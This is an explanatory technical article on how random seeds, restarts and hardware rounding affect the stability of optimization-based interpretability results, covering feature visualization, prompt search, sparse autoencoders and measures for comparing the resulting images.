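# Stability of optimization-based explanations across random seeds and restarts

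## How randomness enters an explanation found by optimization

Researchers find an optimization-based explanation of part of a neural network by running an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a candidate answer step by step until its score stops improving. The candidate can be an image or text that strongly excites one part of the network, or a set of building blocks that add up to the network's internal signals. The search usually starts from random numbers, and a second run from different numbers can return a different result. Whether the difference reflects the network or only the search depends on how the method works and where randomness enters it.

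### Activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. In image networks, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same detector across the image. A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron, and a combination of neurons is another direction in that space. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesizing images that excite parts of a network, reports that random directions also often look meaningful, though less often than the axes do.

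Researchers look beyond single units because many units respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space with 500 axes has room for only 500 perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

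### Three optimization problems

Feature visualization starts from a target, meaning the neuron, channel or direction under study, and looks for an image that excites it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - R(x)\,]$$

where $a(x)$ is the target's activation on image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images. The usual method is gradient ascent. The program computes how the score would change with each pixel, shifts all pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is ordinary network training turned around, since the weights (the network's learned numbers) stay fixed and the input changes. Without the penalty, the result tends to be high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing.

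Prompt search poses the same problem for text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads, can only be swapped for another one. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, maximize

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,\bar H(t)$$

over token sequences $t$. Here $f(t)$ is the target's activation and $\bar H(t)$ measures how improbable the tokens are on average, each given the ones before it, under a language model. A larger $\lambda$ favours readable text over strong activation. Their algorithm keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, one for each of eight values of $\lambda$. In every round, gradients shortlist 512 promising tokens for each position, and the program makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token with a candidate from the shortlist. The best variant for each $\lambda$ goes on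 to the next of 300 rounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than $10^{56}$ possible prompts of this length, so the search sees almost none of them.

Dictionary learning has no target. It looks for a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that a few of them at a time add up to each activation vector the network produces. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, states the classical version:

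$$\min_{W,\,z,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|Wz + b - x\|^2 + 2\lambda\|z\|_1\right], \qquad z \ge 0,\quad \|w_i\| = 1$$

The columns $w_i$ of $W$ are the directions, $z$ holds the coefficients for one activation vector $x$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the L1 penalty, sums the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero.

In this version the optimizer may pick the coefficients freely for every $x$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the form now common in work on language models, has to compute them with one fixed formula. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

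$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If $x$ has $d$ numbers and the dictionary has $n$ directions, then $W_{\text{enc}}$ is $n \times d$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d \times n$, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with $\sigma$, determines how active that direction is. An SAE feature is a direction together with the rule that determines its activity.

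The two main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds the L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each input, sets the rest to zero, and minimizes reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) preferred TopK partly because the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that should stay large. Their largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

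### Why the starting point matters

The starting point hardly matters when a loss is convex, because any minimum the optimizer reaches is as low as any other. But image search and SAE training are not convex, and prompt search has no smooth surface because it moves between discrete tokens.

On a surface with many hills, gradient ascent climbs the hill it starts on and stops at a local optimum, a point better than all its neighbours but possibly much worse than a distant peak. The starting points that lead to one optimum form its basin of attraction. These basins depend on the optimizer as well as on the target. *Feature Visualization* explains that adjusting an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels leaves the optima where they were but enlarges some basins and shrinks others. So the image that turns up most often over many restarts is the one with the widest basin under that optimizer,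 which may not be the input the unit responds to most.

Prompt search can get stuck on a prompt that no single-token replacement improves, even if replacing two tokens together would. Thompson and colleagues found that their algorithm and the older one it builds on often got stuck, so every 30 rounds they discard all prompts but one and let the search spread out again.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an SAE example small enough to check by hand. Suppose the activations have two true features, pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together. An SAE with two units and $k = 1$ could give each feature its own unit and reach zero error. Suppose instead that unit 1 responds to both features with activation 1, and unit 2 never responds. The best direction for unit 1 is then (½, ½), which misses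 each feature by a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1. No small change reduces this loss, because the encoder and decoder are each already optimal given the other. Activating unit 2 slightly has no effect either, since unit 1's larger activation takes the single slot that $k = 1$ allows. Training that reaches this point therefore remains there, with one unit that mixes two features and one that is dead.

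Larger problems have more local minima. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that in a simplified setting, some data give the SAE loss $2^d$ distinct local minima in $d$ dimensions. Dorrell proves that dictionary learning can be reformulated as a convex problem if the dictionary is wide enough, but the guarantee requires about $N^2/2$ directions for $N$ data points. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens, which would require about $8 \times 10^{20}$ directions, but their dictionary had only 16 million.

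### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. The three methods use these numbers at different points.

In image search, random numbers set the starting noise. Many implementations also randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, because a pattern that keeps activating the target under small changes is less likely to be noise. In prompt search, random numbers set the starting tokens and determine which replacements the program tries in each round. Two prompt searches that start from the same text can therefore diverge in the first round.

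In SAE training, the random numbers set the initial weights and the order of the data. Each step adjusts the weights to a small batch of activations, so changing the order changes the path training takes across the loss surface. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, so both papers' results measure only the effect of the initial weights.

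Hardware rounding can make results vary even when the seed is fixed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in varying order. *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated May 2026), a page in the manual of the machine learning library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and GPUs.

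The effect of rounding can be large enough to see. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and seed for six text-to-image models and compared each image generated alone with its counterpart generated in a batch. Exact repeats of a run matched to the last bit, but changing the batch altered the image in nearly every configuration. For one model, structural similarity, where 1 means identical, fell to 0.58, and for another, no image matched across two types of GPU. The study did not test explanation methods, but a feature visualization or an SAE computed on such hardware is exposed to the same rounding. Repeating a run exactly requires the same hardware, software version and batch size as well as the same seed.

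### Three experiments that look alike

Rerunning with a different seed can refer to very different experiments. In a restart, the researcher repeats an input search on the same network and target from a new random start. Thompson and colleagues did this 60 times for one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B. All 60 prompts are inputs to the same neuron, so their activations are directly comparable.

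Retraining a dictionary also leaves the network unchanged, but it replaces the whole set of features. Feature 512 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 512 of the next, so a researcher must look for each feature's counterpart before comparing the two. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3 8B and found counterparts for only 30% of the features.

Retraining a network changes what is being explained. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier hundreds of times, varying one source of randomness at a time. Two networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, on 10.5% when only the rounding behaviour of the GPU library varied, and on 10.7% when all sources varied together. Changing a single weight by the smallest step the computer can represent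 produced nearly as much variation as everything else combined. Training amplified any difference, however small, to about the same size. If two such networks yield different explanations, both may be right, each about its own network. This cannot account for disagreement between restarts or retrained dictionaries, which are the subject here, because the network is the same in both runs.

### Differences that change nothing

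Two SAEs can have different weights and still contain the same decomposition. For example, an SAE's dictionary might have three directions: $d_1$ for French text, $d_2$ for digits and $d_3$ for legal citations. If the SAE computes the coefficients 2, 0 and 5 on some input, its reconstruction is $2d_1 + 5d_3$, leaving out the constant offset.

A second run might store the same directions in the order digits, citations, French. Its coefficients are then 0, 5 and 2, and every column of its decoder differs from the column in the same position in the first run, but the sum is unchanged. Three features can be ordered in six ways. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features, and there is no reason to expect independent runs to store them in the same order.

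A third run might store $d_1$ at twice its length and give it the coefficient 1 instead of 2. The product is the same, so this too changes only how the solution is stored. For a ReLU SAE it would even lower the loss, since the L1 penalty depends on the coefficients but not on the length of the directions. The optimizer could therefore reduce the penalty by lengthening all directions and shrinking all coefficients, without making the code any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues, like Dorrell, prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) define agreement so that two dictionaries are equivalent if reordering and rescaling turn one into the other.

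Some changes preserve the sum but alter what a feature means. The same input also equals $2(d_1 + d_3) + 3d_3$. A dictionary that replaces $d_1$ with the mixed direction $d_1 + d_3$ rebuilds it perfectly, again with two active features, but its "French" feature has become a feature for French legal citations. Other inputs can expose the swap. Plain French text is $d_1$ alone, so rebuilding it now requires subtracting $d_3$ from the mixed direction, which an SAE with non-negative coefficients cannot do. How well the data distinguish such dictionaries depends on which combinations of features occur in them.

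### What the remaining variation can mean

Two runs may still disagree after a researcher has accounted for differences in order and scale. One possible reason is that the target has several facets, or distinct kinds of input to which it responds. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to animal faces and cars, one restart might return a fox and another a car, and both would be correct.

For dictionaries, the counterpart is a set of equally good decompositions. Tang and colleagues built artificial data from known features and trained an SAE that reached almost zero error, although its directions matched none of those features. Unlike the dead-unit trap, this failure does not show up in the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder form in GPT-2, where the features that failed to reappear from run to run still spanned much the same region of activation space, as if each run had divided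 that region along different directions.

The optimization may also be incomplete. Across the 60 prompt searches on the Pythia neuron, the highest activation reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so some runs stopped far below the activation the neuron can reach. Incomplete search can still be hard to distinguish from facets. This neuron's activation exceeds 5 almost only on phrases such as "for example", but many other prompts excite it less strongly. A run that ends at 4 has missed the maximum but may still have found something the neuron responds to.

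Finally, the variation can be an artifact of the method. *Feature Visualization* describes adding a term to the objective that rewards differences among a set of images. The term can reveal real facets of a unit, but it can also add eyes to images of a unit that has nothing to do with eyes. Dorrell raises the same worry about SAEs. A small dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one may have separate features for its digits and its letters. Dorrell attributes such splits to the sparsity objective, which would produce them whether or not the network itself separates the categories.

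Comparing the runs' final scores helps distinguish these cases. Clearly different activations or losses suggest incomplete optimization, while equal scores are consistent with the other interpretations.

Agreement between runs should be treated with the same suspicion. Nguyen and colleagues note that image searches from different random starts often converge to similar pictures, even when a unit responds to several kinds of image, which is why researchers introduced diversity terms. Balagansky and colleagues reported good matches between the features of neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

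## What changes when an image visualization is restarted

Restarting feature visualization by gradient ascent, also called activation maximization, changes only the starting image and any random shifts. The program still represents the image the same way and penalizes the same kinds of pictures, and these choices strongly affect how similar the results from different restarts look.

### From noise to a finished image

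*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) started from an image in which every pixel was an independent random number between 0 and 1. Such starting images are quite similar. They all have the same average grey and no large shapes, and any two have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction. (The average product of two such pixels is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, which gives a ratio of 0.75.) Restarts from this noise therefore search the area around a plain grey image, and may never enter a basin of attraction far from it.

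Starting from a photograph can change the result. In an experiment in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), a photograph of large ostrich heads against a blue sky led to another image of that type, and a photograph of distant ostriches on a plain led to an image of distant ostriches. The optimizer still redrew the main subject completely and produced more than one bird. The start does not always determine the kind of image produced. For the class "fishing reel", two starts led to a close-up of a reel, which was quite different from the starting images.

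From the starting image $x_0$, the program repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The first gradient raises the target's activation $a$, the second lowers the penalty $R$, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the size of each change. This equation contains no random numbers, so with exact arithmetic two runs from the same start would follow the same path. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a variant that adds a little random noise at every step, which widens the range of results.

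The program can change the pixels directly or change other numbers from which it computes them. One option is to build the image as a sum of waves, whose Fourier coefficients give each wave a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). A random start then means random coefficients. Switching to the full set of waves keeps the same optima and changes only their basins, but leaving waves out removes some optima. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) built 256 × 256 images from a 64 × 64 grid of grey waves, which rules out fine texture and leaves 4,096 free values, compared with 196,608 in a colour image of the same size. MACO, a method presented in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), holds all the magnitudes constant and optimizes only the phases, so its restarts share the same mix of coarse and fine detail whatever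 the target is.

A generator network narrows the search further. This second network, $G$, is trained to turn a short code $h$ into a realistic image, and the optimizer looks for the code that maximizes $a(G(h))$. In the version Nguyen and colleagues describe, $h$ has 4,096 numbers. The first code is random, but every result is an image the generator can produce. These images look much better than those from pixel search, though their diversity is limited. Bladon and Bent avoided generators because a face-shaped result could come from what the generator learned about faces instead of from the target's response to them.

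Penalties also restrict the results without adding randomness. A common one is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A single pixel brighter than its surroundings by 1 adds 4 to the sum, one for each neighbour. A 10 × 10 block brighter by 1 adds only 40, or 0.4 per pixel, so the penalty favours large smooth shapes over speckle in every run. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the choice of regularization changes the images significantly and amounts to choosing a search space.

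Random transformations have two opposing effects on the variation between runs. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) used a random shift, or jitter, of 26 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. Jitter adds variation because each run gets its own series of shifts and so follows its own path. It also reduces variation, because only patterns that still excite the target after a shift can build up over many steps.

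Finally, the program needs a stopping rule. Erhan and colleagues continued until the activation hardly rose any more, while Bladon and Bent took 3,000 steps. A fixed number of steps can stop slow runs before they converge and so exaggerate the differences between restarts. Another common rule stops a run once its activation passes a threshold. This makes all successful runs end with nearly equal activations, so their agreement is not evidence about the target.

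Carloni also tried a much larger canvas, 768 pixels wide, with 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The image for "lemon" then contained whole lemons and cut slices, both near and far. A single image, if large enough, can therefore show variety that might otherwise appear only across restarts.

### The evidence that random starts converge

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues cite two works for the claim that different random starts often lead to similar images. One is *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers. It credits the observation to the other work, a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, so the original evidence is a single set of experiments on networks that were tiny by current standards.

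Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network with three hidden layers, on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They optimized an image for units in the second and third layers, rescaling it after every step to the average norm (overall pixel magnitude) of the training data. They started from nine random images. Most led to "roughly the same prominent input pattern", and the highest activations were close to each other. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the image. They suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or these functions have a single dominant peak.

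Erhan and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. With larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the optimization no longer converged to a single solution. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because their distribution was simple. Modern classifiers often take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or about 150,000 numbers, compared with 144 in the patches where different starts gave similar results.

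A decade later, Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, tested convergence on larger networks. They wanted a method that would also work on living neurons, where no gradient is available, so they searched the codes of a generator network with a genetic algorithm. For 500 generations, the algorithm kept 20 images and bred new ones from those that excited the target most. Across ten random initial populations, the standard deviation of the final activation was below 10% of its value. The final images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes.

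Another of Xiao and Kreiman's experiments shows that random starts can agree closely on an activation that a better-chosen start would exceed, at least within the same number of trials. For each unit, they started the search from the 20 photographs in a large collection that activated it most, from 20 in the middle of the ranking, and from the 20 that activated it least. The choice made no difference to the final activation in an early layer, but in later layers, photographs that had activated the unit more led to somewhat higher final activations.

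The method itself may also make the images similar. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes activation maximization as mode-seeking, meaning that it climbs to a peak of the combined score (activation minus penalty) instead of sampling the whole range of images that excite the target. If one peak has a wide basin around grey noise, every restart can reach it, even when the target responds to many other images. Consistent with this, *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) found that varying the start underestimates the diversity of what even fairly low-level units respond to. Other methods explicitly force the images to differ.

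Similar images for different targets would be the clearest sign that the method itself is influencing the result. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) plotted visualizations for five dog breeds alongside real photographs, using a classifier's internal representation. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the images made with Fourier coefficients collapsed to one point, away from all the photographs. The plot reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. Still, restarts for any one of those breeds would presumably have looked consistent, and that consistency would have revealed little about the breed. Agreement between restarts is therefore informative only if images for other targets, made with the same settings, agree less.

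### Restarts on a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent recently ran a set of restarts that can be compared with the old finding. They studied TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from video, and searched for still images that would excite each of seven regions of the visual cortex. The objective was the average predicted activity in the target region, minus the average over the rest of the cortex, minus a small penalty on the strength of the waves. They ran five restarts per region with different seeds and used the same settings for all 35 runs.

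The general kind of image was stable across runs for each region. All five runs for a motion-sensitive region gave streaks, and all five for a region that responds to places gave straight parallel lines. The images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, all had facial features such as eyes, noses or jaws, but in different arrangements. Individual images for the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, could not always be told apart, so the agreement among the V1 images is not specific to V1.

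For the face region, the final activations varied between restarts, but Bladon and Bent judged that recognizability varied more. The run with the highest activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image. They concluded that choosing a representative image by its activation will sometimes pick a less recognizable one, and they recommend inspecting several restarts instead.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that, in the published grid, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their program had ever produced. That image shows that a very recognizable face need not have the highest activation, but it cannot show how much recognizability typically varies over five restarts because it was not a random draw. The researchers also judged the images themselves, knowing which region each one was for, and did no significance tests because they had only five runs per region.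 Choosing by eye, as they recommend, has a similar risk, since someone who expects a face will tend to choose the run that shows one.

Runs also diverged when the seed stayed the same. Bladon and Bent attribute this to rounding on the graphics processor, which used 16-bit numbers. Neighbouring 16-bit values just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding errors are far larger than with 32-bit numbers, and they can grow over 3,000 steps. The results still looked like faces, but the exact pixels were not reproducible.

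Carloni saw similar variation in an ordinary image classifier. Six runs per class started from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed seed, and within each of the eight classes shown, the images were similar but not identical. Carloni did not isolate the cause, which could be rounding or a source of randomness that the seed did not control. The thesis treats the variation as a useful way to see more of what a neuron has learned. That is plausible only if the images differ in content, and rounding can also simply shift the same pattern by a few pixels.

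Both studies imply that anyone measuring the effect of the seed should first rerun the same seed several times and measure how much the results differ. Only variation beyond that level can come from the seed.

### Scoring the agreement between images

The final activation is the easiest quantity to compare, since the optimizer already computes it. It can reveal a weak run, but similar activations are almost no evidence that the images look alike. Bladon and Bent's face image reached an activation of 0.339 in grey and 0.343 in colour, but in the colour version a pink and turquoise high-frequency texture covered the face. Both values were about four times the 0.080 that a photograph of a real face reached.

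Görgün and colleagues ran a larger test of how a network's response to an image compares with the image's recognizability. They used several visualization methods to generate images of classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier DenseNet121 assigned every image made with DeepInversion to the intended class, but CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognized the class in only 10% of them, compared with 71% of real photographs. The study compared methods, not restarts, but it shows how images from a set of runs could all score perfectly on the network under study and still be unrecognizable to an outside observer.

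Pixel distance has the opposite problem, because it counts differences that may not matter to the target. If black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, are shifted by four pixels, every pixel switches color. The distance is then as large as it can be, although a unit that detects stripes anywhere in the image responds equally to both pictures. Structural similarity compares small patches instead of single pixels, but it still depends on where things are.

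Perceptual measures try to solve this by comparing how a trained network represents the two images. LPIPS, one of the most common, has the following form, as given in *E-LPIPS* (2019):

$$d(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat x^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y^{\,l}_{ij}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat x^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the vector of activations at position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. The formula still compares each position in one image with the same position in the other, so it tolerates small shifts better than large ones.

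DreamSim, a newer measure, represents each image as one long vector and compares two images by the cosine distance between their vectors. Each vector joins the outputs of three vision models, which DreamSim's developers then tuned on human choices (*LipSim*, 2023). *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) compares such measures on deliberately corrupted images and finds DreamSim less sensitive to pixel changes that people cannot see. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tests whether a measure rates two crops of one real texture as closer than a real crop and a synthetic one. Over 10,000 pairs per condition, DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS and a third measure, DISTS.

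The choice of measure can strongly affect how similar two images appear to be. *GramStatTexNet* (2026) shows this for texture synthesis, a related task in which the optimizer matches the statistics of a given texture instead of maximizing an activation. The study synthesized 11 textures from five random starts each and compared every result with the original. The results for a pleated texture scored as nearly unrelated to the original on average structural similarity (0.078, where 1 means identical) but as nearly identical on DreamSim distance (0.086, where 0 means identical).

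The seed also affected some textures more than others. The standard deviation of LPIPS across starts was 0.005 for the pleated texture and 0.099 for a striped one, though overall the choice of texture explained far more of the variation than the seed did. These scores measure distance to the original texture. Two images can be equally far from it and still differ greatly from each other, so measuring agreement between restarts requires comparing their images directly.

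Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, directly compared images optimized from different starting photographs. They optimized images for six visual regions in models of eight people's brains, using the same 1,000 starting photographs for each person and region. A second model of each brain, not used in the optimization, then selected the 50 images with the highest predicted response. They compared these images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors a vision model uses to represent them. In all six regions, images for the same person were more similar than images for different people, even though each of the 50 images came from a different photograph. The shared starts therefore cannot explain the similarity, and the comparison across people provides the control that the 2009 experiment lacked.

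This result is limited, however, because the comparison covers only the best 5% of the runs, and the other 950 may have converged on different images. A generator also produced all the images, which makes any two of them more alike than they would be under pixel search. The comparison between people partly corrects for this, since everyone's images came from the same generator.

The same design would suit the TRIBE v2 images. Five restarts for each of seven regions give 70 pairs with the same target and 525 pairs with different targets. If the average distance is much smaller for same-target pairs, the restarts have something in common that is specific to their target. If the two averages are close, the resemblance between restarts comes mostly from the shared settings.

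Perceptual measures can mislead on such images because they were trained on photographs, and visualizations often look very different from photographs. The collapse of the five dog breeds to one point shows that a network may represent strange images as nearly identical even when their targets differ, which would inflate agreement. Ignoring small pixel changes can also be a drawback. The texture on the colour face helped to excite the target, so a measure that overlooked it would miss part of what the optimizer had found. *CLPIPS* (2026) adds that current measures still don't fully match human judgements on specific tasks or by specific users.

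Asking people is the most direct way to test whether two images mean the same thing to them, but the result depends on the question. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well images fitted a given word and, in a separate task, to describe an image without any hint. They note that the first task is biased because the word reveals what the image should show. Free descriptions are therefore safer for comparing restarts. If people who do not know the target describe the images from five runs as "eye", "mask", "dog", "face" and "mask", their answers show both what the runs share and where they differ.

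Even a well-designed human study misses whatever people cannot see or name. Its results may also differ from those of a perceptual measure for good reason. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analyses 13,400 responses from 377 participants on features of six vision models. Models whose representations followed broad human categories had more interpretable features, but models that matched fine-grained human judgements of similarity did not. Two restarts can therefore produce images that are close in perceptual distance and still leave people unsure what either one shows.

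## Testing whether different images show real facets of a unit

Because random restarts can miss facets, researchers also deliberately seek varied images by choosing different starting images or rewarding differences between the results. These methods produce varied images for almost any unit, including one with a single facet, so variety alone does not show that a unit has several facets.

### Why counting restarts is not enough

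Take a unit whose input $x$ is a point on a circle of radius 1. It outputs the larger of $x \cdot a$ and $x \cdot b$, where $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. If $\theta$ is the angle of $x$, the activation is

$$f(\theta) = \max(2\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

The unit has two facets, a peak of 2 at 0° and a peak of 1 at 90°. Gradient ascent climbs whichever term is larger at the start. The cosine term is larger on the half circle from −116.6° to 63.4°, so every start there ends at 0°, and every start on the other half ends at 90°. Uniformly random starts therefore reach each peak half the time, even though one is twice as high as the other.

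Making $a$ ten times longer would raise its peak to 20 but leave a restart's chance of ending there at one half, because the border between the two basins is always a straight line through the centre of the circle. The number of restarts that end at a facet therefore does not measure how strongly the unit responds there or how often such inputs occur in real data.

Keeping only the best restart is no better, because the weaker facet would almost always vanish from the explanation even though half the runs found it. Out of ten runs, the best one ends at 0° unless all ten end at 90°, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A rule that discards every result below 80% or 90% of the maximum would also remove the weaker facet. Grouping the runs by where they end keeps both facets, and reporting each group's activation shows how strong each facet is.

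### Searching for variety on purpose

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) replaces the random start with one starting image per suspected facet. For a neuron that stands for a class, such as "bell pepper", the program records the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class produces in a late layer. It reduces each photograph's activations to two numbers, which place similar photographs close together on a map, and divides the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, it averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, and starts gradient ascent from the blurry result.

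The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront from the car park. Hidden neurons have no class, so the program instead clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated each neuron.

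Ten clusters always give ten pictures, however many facets the neuron has. For class neurons, the clusters also come from the labels rather than the neuron's activation, so they may only reflect the different ways people photograph an object such as a pepper. The network classified one of the grocery store images as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second for both. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* treats this as a success, since many real photographs in that class show rows of fruit. But the fruit was probably already in the mean image the optimizer started from, and an optimizer that only kept what it started with would give the same result.

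The diversity term from *Feature Visualization* instead works on several images at once and compares them by their Gram matrices. In the seminar slides on the method by Vogt, each entry of the matrix is the product of two channels summed over all positions $p$ in the image:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between the Gram matrices, summed over all pairs of images. A Gram matrix records which channels are active together but not where, so moving a pattern sideways hardly changes it. The term therefore rewards adding a new texture but barely rewards moving an existing one.

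Cadena and colleagues wanted to find exactly such shifts, so their 2018 method measures distance in a way that depends on position. They maximize

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

for a batch of $n$ images. The first sum is the target's activation, and $P(x_i)$ is the probability of an image under a model of natural images. The distance $d$ compares the two images' activations in the layer just before the target, position by position.

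The last term uses the smallest distance in the batch because an average can be high even when some images are identical. For example, six striped images might differ only in phase, the position of the stripes. If three have a phase of 0° and three have 180°, the average difference between pairs is 108°. Spacing all six 60° apart also gives an average of 108°, but the smallest difference is 0° in the first batch and 60° in the second.

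### How the weight can create differences

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search gives up for variety. A unit with one preferred direction and no other facet shows the danger. Suppose it outputs $\cos\theta$ on the same circle as before, and the program optimizes two images with the objective

$$\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \lambda\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

The best solution places the two images at equal angles $\varphi$ on either side of the peak. The objective is then $2\cos\varphi + 2\lambda\sin\varphi$, which is largest when $\tan\varphi = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ both images are at the peak. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 11° apart, and with $\lambda = 1$ they are 90° apart and each reaches only 71% of the maximum. The difference between them is perpendicular to the unit's preferred direction, so it contributes nothing to the activation and exists only because the objective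 rewards it. In an image, this difference might be a background colour or the extra eyes that *Feature Visualization* warns about.

Limiting the loss of activation reduces this effect but does not remove it. Even if both images must keep 90% of the maximum activation, they can be 52° apart.

Cadena and colleagues chose the weight using such a limit. They doubled $\lambda$ repeatedly from 0.02 to 20.48 and, for each unit, kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum, a threshold they had set by looking at the images. But an average can hide a failure, since it is still 90% if five images reach 100% and a sixth reaches only 40%. Reporting each image's activation avoids this problem.

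A limit on the drop in activation also needs a baseline, because some diversity is possible for any unit. Cadena and colleagues ran the same search on the image classifier VGG-19 and on a copy with random weights. All 256 units they studied in one layer of the trained network allowed more diversity than units in the random copy. In the trained layer, the smallest distance between images at least doubled, and for some units grew 100-fold, while the average activation fell by no more than 10%. Most of this diversity must therefore come from training rather than from the architecture or the diversity term.

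The method also gave different results for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which were trained on the same photographs. It found almost no units in the early layers of ResNet-50 that tolerated a change of phase. A term that simply created phase differences would presumably have created them in both networks.

### Known answers and paths between images

Methods can be tested on simulated cells, where the correct answer is known. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation in one particular position, or phase. Complex cells respond to the same stripes at any phase. A sound method should therefore return one image for a simple cell and images covering the full range of phases for a complex one.

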